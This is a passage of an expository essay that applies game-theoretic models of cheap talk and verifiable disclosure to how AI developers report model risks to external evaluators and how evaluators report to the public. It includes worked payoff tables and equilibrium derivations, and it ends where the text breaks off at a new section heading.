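# Honest communication between parties with partly conflicting interests, and its application to AI developers and external evaluators

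## The setting and the kinds of conflict

Strategic communication, a part of game theory, studies what one party can learn from another when their interests partly conflict. For example, a job applicant knows her ability better than the employer who decides where to place her, and a ministry knows what a project needs better than the parliament that votes on its funding. The better-informed side can slant its account, and the other side knows this. How much the other side can still learn depends heavily on how far their interests diverge and on whether anyone can check the message.

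The same question now comes up between AI developers and external evaluators, the outside bodies that test developers' systems or review their safety claims. Suppose a developer has built and tested a new model. It knows a good deal about how dangerous the model is, for instance whether it would help a criminal break into a hospital's network. The evaluator has to judge the model knowing less, and the public then acts on that judgment. "The public" here means users, insurers, investors and policymakers, the outsiders whom *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists as bearing the consequences. The developer wants to sell its model but presumably also wants to avoid causing a disaster, so it agrees with the evaluator about some things and not about others.

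### Sender, receiver, payoff, equilibrium

The sender knows a fact, called the state, that the receiver does not. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the order of play. Chance picks a state θ, with odds that both parties know. The sender observes θ and sends a message m. The receiver hears m and takes an action a. Each party then gets a payoff, u_S(a, θ) for the sender and u_R(a, θ) for the receiver, which is a number that measures how much that party values the outcome, whether in money, reputation or lives. Neither payoff depends directly on m, so in this simplest version the message matters only through its effect on the receiver's action. Neither party commits in advance to a rule for reporting or responding.

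A simple version of the AI case has two states and two actions. The model is either safe or dangerous, and the evaluator either clears it or holds it back. The evaluator scores 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for holding back a safe model and −3 for clearing a dangerous one. These numbers are made up, but they determine how cautious the evaluator is. If it puts the probability of danger at p, clearing the model has an expected score of (1 − p) − 3p and holding it back has an expected score of −(1 − p) + p. Clearing is better only when p is below one third.

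An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that meets three conditions. In every state, the developer sends a message that serves it best, given how the evaluator will respond. The evaluator takes the action that serves it best, given what it believes after hearing the message. The evaluator forms those beliefs by applying the ordinary rules of probability to how developers in each state report. If developers with dangerous models say "safe" exactly as often as developers with safe ones, hearing "safe" cannot change the evaluator's beliefs.

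An equilibrium in this sense need not be a good outcome. Suppose the evaluator ignores every message, and the developer, knowing this, sends messages unrelated to the state. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that it exists even when the parties want exactly the same thing, but they think it is an absurd description of people who share a language and have no reason to lie.

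### Four tables

In the tables below the evaluator's payoffs never change. Only the developer's do. Each cell gives the developer's payoff first and the evaluator's second.

Start with identical interests:

| State | Evaluator clears the model | Evaluator holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Dangerous | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

Every mistake by the evaluator also hurts the developer, so the developer has no motive to cause one. This can hold even if their payoffs differ in size. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a worker, Sally, has high or low ability, and a firm, Rayco, can give her a demanding or an undemanding job. If her ability is high, the demanding job gives her a payoff of 2 and the firm 1. If it is low, the undemanding job gives her 1 and the firm 3. The wrong job gives both nothing. Sally and the firm therefore want the same assignment whatever her ability, so she has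 no reason to lie about it.

With partly shared interests, the parties agree on some comparisons of outcomes and disagree on others:

| State | Evaluator clears the model | Evaluator holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, 1 | −3, −1 |
| Dangerous | −1, −3 | 1, 1 |

Here both parties want a safe model released and a dangerous one held back, but the evaluator worries more about clearing a dangerous model, and the developer worries more about blocking a safe one. If the developer knew for certain whether its model was dangerous, the two would agree on the verdict. But developers mostly have evidence rather than certainty, and then the two can disagree. By the same arithmetic as before, this developer wants its model cleared whenever the probability of danger is below two thirds, while the evaluator wants it cleared only below one third. If the developer's private tests point to a probability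 of 20% or 90%, both want the same verdict. At 50%, only the developer wants the model cleared, so it has a reason to make its results sound better than they are.

When the state is a matter of degree, a single number can often describe the conflict. This number, the bias b, is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver would want if informed. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally has ability t and would most like the firm to believe it is t + b. She wants the higher pay that comes with a better opinion of her, but not a job so demanding that she fails at it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) gives a policy example in which both parties want spending on a public project to depend on what the project needs, but the sender always wants somewhat more. For an AI developer, b might be the gap between the safeguards the developer would choose and the heavier ones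 an informed evaluator would ask for. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) introduced the standard model of communication under such a bias.

A one-directional motive is simpler and cruder. The developer wants approval, whatever the truth:

| State | Evaluator clears the model | Evaluator holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Dangerous | 1, −3 | −1, 1 |

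A company might be in this position if it earns revenue from a launch immediately but the harm comes later or falls on other people. Farrell and Rabin change their first example into this kind of case by supposing that the demanding job pays better and that the firm can't easily monitor performance. Sally then wants the demanding job even if she is bad at it.

In the last table the interests are strictly opposed. Whatever one party gains, the other loses, in every state and for every action:

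| State | Evaluator clears the model | Evaluator holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Dangerous | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |

This developer benefits whenever the evaluator reaches the wrong verdict, so it wants dangerous models on the market and safe ones kept off it. A saboteur might have these preferences, but it is hard to think of an ordinary company that would.

The last two tables differ only in the row for safe models, since in both a developer with a dangerous model wants to deceive the evaluator. A developer with a one-directional motive and a safe model wants the evaluator to see the truth and would help to show it. A strictly opposed developer with a safe model wants the evaluator to think it dangerous. When a mistaken verdict is corrected, the strictly opposed developer loses exactly what the evaluator gains, so it would never welcome a check, whether its model is safe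 or dangerous. In Wolitzky's notation, the one-directional motive means that u_S does not vary with θ, and strict opposition means that u_S = −u_R. Someone who calls the relation between AI companies and evaluators "adversarial" may mean either, and the two call for different remedies. Better means of proof can gain the cooperation of a developer with a one-directional motive and a safe model, but not of any developer whose interests are strictly opposed to the evaluator's.

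Strict opposition also requires more than opposite rankings of the outcomes. Farrell and Rabin mention a worker who, if able, would like the undemanding job so that she can loaf, and, if not, would like the demanding job for its better salary. She and the firm disagree about the right job in both cases, but the size of her gain or loss need not match the size of the firm's. Wolitzky warns that results for strictly opposed payoffs do not carry over to merely opposite rankings. Two people who rank three outcomes in opposite orders may both prefer the middle one to a coin toss between the extremes, which gives them a shared interest.

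### Where the question comes from

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) drew the contrast between common and opposed interests that later work on communication started from. He complained that game theorists divided games into zero-sum and everything else, and so had no name for the opposite extreme from pure conflict.

Schelling imagined Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, unable to communicate, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, their interests are strictly opposed. If both win by getting off at the same station, no matter which, their problem is one of pure coordination. Schelling wrote that players benefit from secrecy in pure conflict and from disclosure in pure coordination.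 He was most interested in a third variant, in which both win by meeting but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another. He called this a mixed-motive game and remarked that English has no good word for the relation between the players, who are neither partners nor opponents.

Schelling proposed plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. The points all fall on a downward-sloping straight line if the players' interests are strictly opposed, and on an upward-sloping one if their interests are identical. A game is mixed-motive if some pairs of points slope up and others slope down. By that test the one-directional table is a mixed-motive game too, since the parties agree about safe models and disagree about dangerous ones. It still deserves separate treatment, because the receiver can learn very little from a sender who wants the same thing in every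 state. According to Wolitzky, Crawford and Sobel's model came from thinking about the cases between Schelling's two extremes.

### Three kinds of message

The tables show what the parties want but not what the sender is able to say, which can matter as much. Sobel opens with a telephone message from an old friend, a framed degree in a doctor's office and a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic.

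Leaving a phone message takes almost no effort, and the friend can say anything in it, true or not. Messages that take no effort to send, bind nobody, and can't be checked are called cheap talk. Cheap talk can still carry information if the listener's mistake would hurt the speaker.

A doctor faces large penalties for faking a medical degree, so patients can reasonably assume that hers is real, but she does not have to display every certificate she has or mention the exam she failed. This is verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Formally, the set of available messages depends on the state, because senders can use some messages only when they are true. Silence then becomes informative, and under some conditions it arouses enough suspicion that almost every sender discloses, which is called unraveling.

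Evidence of this kind often works in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did, but not that she plays no better, since she may have played badly on purpose. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI have the same limit. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behavior an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. A test can therefore establish that a model is dangerous much more firmly than that it is safe, which is what developers usually want to show.

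The celebrity's endorsement falls between the phone message and the degree. The manufacturer pays a fee for it, and the celebrity's reputation may suffer if the product turns out to be bad, so an endorsement is probably easier to get for a good product than for a bad one. A false endorsement is still possible. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a sender who is penalized for misrepresenting the state, and finds that senders inflate their claims by an amount that depends on the size of the penalty.

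Sobel treats verifiable evidence as the limiting case in which lying costs so much that nobody attempts it. This places all three on one scale, from no cost of lying to a prohibitive one. The same sentence can fall at different points on the scale depending on where it appears. "Our model cannot plan a cyberattack" is cheap talk in a blog post, but lying has a cost if the sentence appears in a statement to a regulator that fines developers for false claims. Supporting evidence may be verifiable if the evaluator can run the tests itself. *Verification Required* (2026) criticizes the classic models for leaving out such gradations in credibility. The criticism seems fair for AI, where much of what a developer offers falls between bare assertion and proof.

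### Who the evaluators are, and the two links

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. Only a few small organizations carry them out. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized nonprofits and government-backed institutes together employ perhaps a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced systems.

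METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts substantial free use of their models. Apollo Research, which specializes in AI systems that covertly work against their developers' intentions, also began under a nonprofit sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its structure (Apollo Research, 2026). It has raised money from investors and is building tools for monitoring AI agents, which it plans to offer first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Its customers may therefore include companies whose models it evaluates.

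Governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, tests leading systems before their public release and briefs policymakers on the results. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some developers also hire conventional commercial auditors to check their information security. In a newer arrangement, an embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI has signed agreements for such assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

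All of these bodies stand between developers and the public, and communication can be dishonest on either side of them. The developer is the sender when it reports to the evaluator. It can withhold results, grant access to one version of a model and not another, or describe its safeguards too favorably. The evaluator is the sender when it reports to the public, and it has interests of its own. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to future models, which may lead them to soften or omit critical findings. This dependence can bias even an evaluator that shares the public's concerns exactly and has been offered no money.

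The developer also affects the second link. According to Brundage and colleagues, it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. For example, before METR (2026) could publish its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

Repairing one link does not repair the other. An evaluator with deep access but no freedom to publish may learn the truth while the public learns nothing. If it is free to publish but has no access, it can report little beyond what any customer could find out and what the developer chose to tell it. Readers of the published report may be unable to distinguish these failures, because a mild conclusion may come from an evaluator that found nothing, could not look, or could not say what it found.

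## Models in which messages cannot be checked

A receiver that cannot check a message can still consider why the sender chose it. Game theorists have worked out exactly how much the receiver can learn this way for several kinds of conflict of interest.

### Strictly opposed interests

If the parties' interests are strictly opposed, talk changes neither side's expected payoff. The sender can always send messages that don't depend on what it knows, and the receiver can always ignore them, so neither has to accept less than it would get without talk. Since one side can gain only if the other loses, neither can gain from talk either.

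In any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the receiver's expected payoff is the same as it would be without messages. Let v be the best expected payoff the receiver can get by acting on the prior odds alone. The receiver gets at least v in equilibrium, because it could ignore every message and take the action that earns v. The sender could choose its messages at random, without regard to the state. The receiver's actions would then also be unrelated to the state, so they would earn it at most v on average. Because the sender's payoff is the negative of the receiver's, the sender can secure at least −v this way, so it must get at least −v in equilibrium. The receiver therefore gets at most v, and so exactly v.

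Suppose the developer is strictly opposed to the evaluator, as in the earlier table, and one model in five is dangerous. An evaluator that hears nothing should clear every model, for an expected score of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, which gives the developer −0.2. If the developer told the truth and the evaluator believed it, the evaluator would score 1 and the developer −1, so the developer would do better by sending random messages. In equilibrium, the expected scores stay at 0.2 and −0.2 whatever the two say to each other.

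Messages may still move the evaluator's beliefs a little, but they cannot improve its decisions on average. Suppose one message raises the evaluator's estimate of the probability of danger to 30% and another lowers it to 10%. The evaluator's threshold is one third, so it clears the model either way, and the developer does not care which message it sends.

*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) shows that part of this argument holds for cheap talk in general: the worst a sender can do to a receiver is to transmit no information. But a zero-sum game is the only kind in which the sender always wants the worst outcome for the receiver.

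This is why the proof needs opposite payoffs, not just opposite rankings. In an invented example, an evaluator has one week to inspect two systems, one of which has a serious flaw. The developer knows which one, and the evaluator thinks both equally likely. If the evaluator spends the week on the flawed system, the evaluator gets 1 and the developer gets 0. These payoffs are reversed if the week goes to the sound system. The evaluator can also split the week. If the systems share most of their code, a split inspection goes quickly and each side gets 0.9. If they don't, it wastes both sides' time and each gets 0.1. Only the developer knows whether the systems share most of their code, and both cases are equally likely.

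The two sides rank the three options in exactly opposite orders in every state, but talking helps them both. The developer truthfully reports whether the systems share code, without revealing anything about where the flaw is. If they do share code, the evaluator splits the week and both sides get 0.9. If they don't, the evaluator picks a system by coin toss and both expect 0.5. A lie would lower the developer's expected payoff by 0.4 in either case. On average each side gets 0.7, compared with 0.5 without talking.

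### Partly shared interests

The model that Crawford and Sobel introduced covers senders who want the receiver's action to follow the state, but with a constant slant. In its most common version the state θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For an AI developer, let θ be how widely a model can safely be released, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (to anyone, without restrictions). The evaluator recommends a breadth of release, a. Each side's loss is the square of its distance from what it wants:

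- evaluator's loss: (a − θ)²
- developer's loss: (a − θ − b)²

Both sides know the bias b.

Full honesty fails for any b above 0. If the evaluator believed every claim, a developer in state θ would claim θ + b and get the release it wants. If the evaluator subtracted b from every claim, the developer would add 2b. The same problem arises with any code from which the evaluator could work out θ exactly, because the developer would send the message meant for state θ + b.

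The failure depends on the developer being able to exaggerate by a small amount, which is always possible on a continuous scale. Wolitzky gives a version with only four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Honesty still fails if b = 3/16, because a developer in state 0 that claims 1/4 and is believed gets a result 1/16 from its ideal, instead of 3/16. But if b is 1/8 or less, honesty is an equilibrium, because when the evaluator believes the developer, even the smallest lie overshoots the developer's ideal by at least as much as the truth falls short of it.

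The developer can credibly report a range. Suppose the evaluator takes two different actions in equilibrium, a lower one a and a higher one a′. The developer prefers whichever is closer to θ + b. It is indifferent in one state, θ*, where θ* + b lies halfway between the two actions. Below θ* it prefers a, and above θ* it prefers a′. An evaluator that hears the message leading to a therefore knows that the state is at most θ*, so a is at most θ*. The halfway point is then at least b above a, so a′ is at least 2b above a. Only a limited number of actions spaced that far apart fit between 0 and 1. Each action corresponds to its own interval of states, and the evaluator in effect learns from the developer's message only which interval the state is in.

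The next step is to find the intervals. Call the cutpoints θ₀ = 0, θ₁, and so on up to θ_N = 1, where N is the number of intervals. Since all states are equally likely, the evaluator responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. A developer exactly at a cutpoint must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the one for the interval above, or developers just to one side of the cutpoint would switch. Its ideal, θₙ + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints:

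θₙ + b = ½ [ (θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and this sum must equal 1. The first interval has a positive length only if

N(N − 1) < 1/(2b)

Two intervals are possible only if b is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. Once b reaches 1/4, a single interval covers every state, and the outcome is the same as if the developer had kept silent. The parties still agree about a good deal, since both want a much wider release in state 0.9 than in state 0.1, but the developer has no credible way to report which state holds.

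If N intervals are possible, so is every smaller number. Crawford and Sobel's original proof of this contained an error. Wolitzky credits the repair to 2019 work by Kandori and Kono, and a published correction followed in 2021.

The evaluator's expected loss follows from the lengths of the intervals. The state falls in an interval of length L with probability L, and the average squared error there is L²/12, so the interval contributes L³/12 to the expected loss. The table gives the results for the largest possible number of intervals.

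| Bias b | Intervals | Shortest | Longest | Evaluator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

### A worked case

When b = 0.12, 1/(2b) is about 4.17, so two intervals are possible (2 × 1 = 2, which is below 4.17) and three are not (3 × 2 = 6, which is above it). If the first interval has length ℓ, the second has length ℓ + 0.48, so 2ℓ + 0.48 = 1 and the cut is at 0.26. Developers in states below 0.26 in effect say "restrict this model", and the evaluator recommends 0.13. The rest in effect say "release it widely", and the evaluator recommends 0.63. The words don't matter as long as both sides understand them the same way.

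A developer at 0.26 would like a recommendation of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both of the possible recommendations, 0.13 and 0.63, so it is indifferent between them. A developer at 0.20 would like 0.32. If it calls for restrictions, the recommendation is 0.19 too low, and if it exaggerates, the recommendation is 0.31 too high, so it admits the problem. A developer at 0.30 would like 0.42 and prefers the higher recommendation, although an informed evaluator would have recommended 0.30.

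The evaluator's expected loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, under babbling and 0 under full honesty. Even with this much bias, talk removes more than half of the loss. The unfavorable message narrows the state to a range of width 0.26, but the favorable one narrows it only to a range of width 0.74. The evaluator therefore learns much more from a developer's admission that its model needs tight restrictions than from an assurance that it doesn't.

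The developer also gains from being informative. After every message the evaluator's recommendation equals the average state, given that message, so its errors average out to zero. When the developer's squared loss is written out, the part that combines the error with b therefore vanishes, leaving

developer's expected loss = evaluator's expected loss + b²

The second term, b², is the same in every equilibrium, so before the developer learns the state, both sides rank the equilibria in the same order and prefer the most informative one. Here b² is 0.0144. The developer expects to lose about 0.050 with two intervals and 0.098 under babbling, but would lose only 0.0144 with full honesty. It would therefore commit to honesty in advance if it could, but the evaluator knows that the developer will be tempted to exaggerate once it learns the state.

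A longer conversation can help, though perhaps not by much. Wolitzky describes an example by Krishna and Morgan with b = 0.1, where the best single message reveals only whether the state is above 0.3. In their version, the sender first reveals whether the state is above 0.2. The two sides then run a lottery that neither can rig, and with probability 5/9 the sender gets to reveal whether the state is also above 0.4. The risk that the receiver will learn only that the state is above 0.2 makes senders in states below 0.2 willing to say so at the start. Both sides do better, but the receiver's expected loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

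### Which equilibrium to expect

Babbling is an equilibrium however small the bias is, even when the parties' interests are identical. The model by itself therefore allows any outcome from uninformative messages up to the maximum number of intervals.

Economists usually assume the most informative equilibrium, arguing that both sides prefer it. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find this reason compelling, because the sender's preference holds only before it learns the state. Once they know the state, some senders prefer babbling, where the receiver ignores the message. With b = 0.12, for example, a developer in state 0.38 wants a recommendation of 0.5, and it gets 0.5 under babbling but 0.63 with two intervals.

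The usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria don't help either. They restrict what the receiver can believe after a message that nobody was expected to send. When messages don't directly affect payoffs, senders can randomize over all of them, so no message is unexpected. Farrell proposed a stricter test, in which the sender can invent new messages that the receiver must believe under certain conditions. This test is too strict, because in the uniform case with squared losses it rejects every equilibrium outcome whenever there is more than one.

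Chen and colleagues propose a condition called "no incentive to separate". It applies only to the sender in the lowest state, here a developer whose model should not be released at all. An equilibrium fails the condition if that developer would prefer to reveal its state and be believed. The idea is that such an admission should be credible, since a sender who wants to look better than it is has little reason to claim the worst.

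With b = 0.12, a developer in state 0 wants a recommendation of 0.12. If it confessed its state, it would get 0, which is 0.12 from its ideal. Under babbling it gets 0.5, which is 0.38 from its ideal, so it would rather confess, and babbling fails the test. With two intervals it gets 0.13, which is only 0.01 from its ideal, so it would not confess.

The same result holds in general. The developer in state 0 gets ℓ/2, half the length of the first interval, and prefers this to confessing as long as ℓ is at most 4b. Substituting the formula for ℓ turns that condition into N(N + 1) ≥ 1/(2b), which holds exactly when N + 1 intervals would not fit, so only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

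Chen and colleagues give several reasons to accept the condition. If senders can prove that their state is no higher than it really is, every equilibrium that fails the condition is ruled out, even though no sender is tempted to understate. The condition also follows if there is a small chance that the sender is honest and a small chance that the receiver is credulous. As both chances shrink to zero, the surviving equilibria all satisfy it. A tiny penalty for lying has the same effect.

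The arguments from honesty, credulity and lying costs also require that senders in higher states never send lower messages. The argument from lying costs further requires that receivers never respond to a higher message with a lower action. These assumptions are natural if messages have ordinary meanings, but the results depend heavily on them. Without such a restriction, any equilibrium in a game with finitely many states, messages and actions, including babbling, can survive a small chance of honesty and credulity. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) later reached a similar conclusion by a different route, also requiring monotonic strategies. Under a standard regularity condition, a single informative equilibrium remains after players discard dominated strategies step by step, and players who keep adjusting to each other's last move reach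 the same equilibrium.

The condition does not always select a single equilibrium. In an example with three states, 0, 1/2 and 1, and a bias below 1/4, Chen and colleagues find that it rules out babbling but allows both full honesty and an equilibrium in which the sender reveals only whether the state is 0. Overall, the case against babbling seems good when the parties share a language and the bias is moderate, but the case for expecting them to communicate exactly the maximum amount of information is weaker.

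### A sender that always wants approval

A developer with a one-directional motive wants its model cleared whether or not the model is dangerous. If saying "safe" led to clearance more often than saying "dangerous", every developer would say "safe", and the evaluator would learn nothing from it. In equilibrium, therefore, all the messages that developers use must lead to the same chance of clearance.

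Suppose half of all models are dangerous and the payoffs are those in the earlier table. The evaluator does best to hold every model back, for an expected score of 0, whereas an evaluator who knew which models were dangerous would score 1. Developers of safe models are also worse off, because developers of dangerous models can make all the same claims. The result is the same on a continuous scale. Chen and colleagues note that if the sender always prefers a higher action, the only equilibrium outcome is uninformative.

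The results change when the sender knows about more than one matter. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) models a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller wants to make a sale and doesn't care which good it is. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows the two values. Only the buyer knows the value of buying neither, which is also between 0 and 1.

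If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys if walking away is worth less than that, so the probability of a sale is 1/2. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects that good to be worth 2/3, and the probability of a sale rises to 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie, because naming either good leads to a sale with the same probability. The buyer's expected payoff also rises, from 0.625 to about 0.722. The seller still can't convey whether both goods are bad. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that in a symmetric version with any number of products, a seller limited to cheap talk can do no better than name the best one.

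Praise for one good is credible here because it implicitly criticizes the other. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some such trade-off is always available if the state has at least two dimensions, the receiver acts on its best estimate of each, and the sender's preferences are continuous, known to the receiver and independent of the state. The possible states can be pictured as a square, divided by a line through some point inside it. The sender reveals which side of the line the state is on, and the receiver forms one estimate for each side. The sender will usually prefer one of these estimates. Rotating the line 180 degrees about the point swaps the two sides and so reverses the sender's preference. Because the preference changes continuously as the line rotates, the sender must be indifferent at some angle, where it has no motive to lie. The argument needs at least two dimensions because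 on a one-dimensional scale the dividing line is a single point, which cannot be rotated.

The sender may favor one dimension heavily and still be credible. In one example, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are and gains four times as much from exaggerating the first. The audience allows for this, so its estimate of the exaggerated scandal's seriousness rises only slightly if the network plays up the first, but a lot if it plays up the second.

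An AI developer could similarly say that its model is more worrying in one area, such as hacking, than in another, such as biology. An evaluator with limited time could use that to decide what to test first. But the developer might prefer to keep quiet. The seller gains from talk because it needs only one of its goods to look attractive, whereas a developer may need every danger to look small. Suppose that a model has two dangers, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The evaluator approves the model only if the higher of its two estimates is below a tolerance, which the developer does not know and which is also equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With no communication, both estimates are 1/2, and so is the chance of approval. If the developer reveals which danger is greater, the higher estimate rises to 2/3 and the chance of approval falls to 1/3. The theorem still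 guarantees an informative equilibrium, but it leaves the developer worse off than no communication would. Wolitzky questions whether such equilibria are reasonable, since the sender has no "right to remain silent" in them, though he adds that the standard refinements do not eliminate them.

### Credibility through vagueness

Lipnowski and Ravid find that a sender with a fixed motive can also be believed if it makes its most self-serving message less informative. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it has at least a 3/4 chance of being the good one. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first passes and 0 if neither does, regardless of which is good.

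If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend the second reform. If the lawmaker ignored them all, neither reform would pass. In an equilibrium between these extremes, the think tank always recommends the second reform when it is good, and one time in three when it is bad. The second reform is then good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/3) = 3/4 when the think tank recommends it. At that probability the lawmaker is indifferent between passing the reform and rejecting it, and passes it half the time, which gives the think tank an average payoff of 1. A recommendation of the first reform is always true, so the lawmaker follows it, and the think tank again gets 1. Because both recommendations give the same average payoff, the think tank is willing to recommend the second reform one time in three when it is bad.

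The lawmaker benefits only when the think tank recommends the first reform, which the think tank likes less. With the payoffs in Wolitzky's version (1/3 for passing the good reform, −1 for passing the bad one), the lawmaker gets 1/9 on average, compared with 1/3 if it knew which reform was good.

Lipnowski and Ravid generalize this into a method for finding the most such a sender can get. They plot the sender's best payoff for each belief the receiver might hold, assuming the receiver responds optimally. The sender would like to split the receiver's prior belief into a mixture of more favorable ones. It can do so credibly only if those beliefs all give it the same payoff, since otherwise it would always send the message with the higher payoff. Only flat lines can therefore join points on the plot. The resulting upper limit is called the quasiconcave envelope. A sender that could commit in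 advance to a rule for its recommendations could also use sloping lines, and in the example it would get 5/3 instead of the 1 it gets from cheap talk.

### Whether fixed-motive talk is robust

The seller and the think tank are each exactly indifferent between their messages, yet the equilibrium requires them to choose according to facts they don't care about. Suppose the seller earns slightly more on one of the goods, and the buyer doesn't know which or by how much. Almost every seller then has a favorite message and sends it whatever the truth is, so the buyer learns nothing. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) recounts that even slight uncertainty of this kind destroys every informative equilibrium in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model.

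Chakraborty and Harbaugh had already shown that a sender's talk can still be informative if the sender knows about more matters than there are possible sets of preferences, or if one set of preferences is far more likely than the rest. For example, a salesperson who may or may not favor one of two companies can still be informative about three products. The negative result applies when the possible preferences form a continuum and none has a positive probability on its own, which seems the more realistic assumption.

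Steg and colleagues make a different change, letting the sender care slightly about the state while the receiver still knows its preferences. With two states, some equilibria disappear. In the think tank example, payoffs strictly between 0 and 1 do not survive, but the best payoff, 1, does. The sender's best payoff always survives in their sense, which requires only that some range of nearby preferences supports it. If they required every nearby preference to support an equilibrium, only babbling would survive. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) instead gives the receiver a little private information. According to Steg and colleagues' summary, an informative equilibrium that is best for the sender then survives only if it sometimes reveals a state completely. The think tank's equilibrium does this, since a recommendation of the first reform is always true.

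An evaluator is unlikely to know exactly how much a developer would lose from restrictions in one area compared with another. If the developer has no stake in the truth, its statement about which danger is greater may therefore reflect only which restrictions would hurt it less. But a developer that would itself suffer from a disaster has some reason to point the evaluator toward the real danger. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) finds that informative talk can become robust again if the sender's preferences depend slightly on the true state, provided that this dependence outweighs the private quirks in those preferences.

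## Models in which evidence can be withheld but not forged

A developer that always wants approval cannot credibly describe a single danger in words. But if it has test results that it can hide but not alter, it may end up revealing all of them, including the bad ones. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) made this unraveling argument about sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

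### Five grades

Suppose a developer's private tests put its model in one of five safety grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all equally likely. The evaluator allows a breadth of release equal to its estimate of the grade, and the developer always wants a broader release. The developer can publish its results or stay silent.

If every developer stayed silent, the evaluator would estimate 3, so developers with grades 4 and 5 would do better by publishing. The silent developers would then have only grades 1 to 3, which average 2, so a developer with grade 3 would publish too.

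| Grades still silent | Their average | Grades that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4, 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

At the end only a party with grade 1 stays silent, so its silence reveals its grade. The players reason through these steps without acting them out. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience with a seller, because they can work out that only a seller of the lowest quality would profit from saying nothing.

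A vague claim helps a seller no more than silence does. In Grossman's example, a box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller's label must be true but can be incomplete. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven.

Milgrom's proof covers every kind of truthful report. A developer can always publish everything, so in equilibrium none gets less than its true grade. The evaluator's estimates are right on average, so the average grade given equals the average true grade. No developer can therefore get more than its true grade, because another would have to get less.

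Milgrom also finds an equilibrium that resembles babbling, but he rejects it because the buyer would have to ignore proof that matters to her decision. This objection does not apply to babbling in cheap talk, where messages prove nothing.

Grossman chose to model a monopolist with no future customers because a seller with no competitors and no reputation to protect has the strongest motive to mislead. The seller still reveals everything, so in this model a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

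The argument assumes that the evaluator knows the developer has results, that publishing them is free, that the evaluator assumes the worst when the developer publishes nothing, and that developers in every grade want the evaluator's estimate to move in the same direction. Dropping each assumption makes the argument fail in a different way.

### Developers that may have nothing to show

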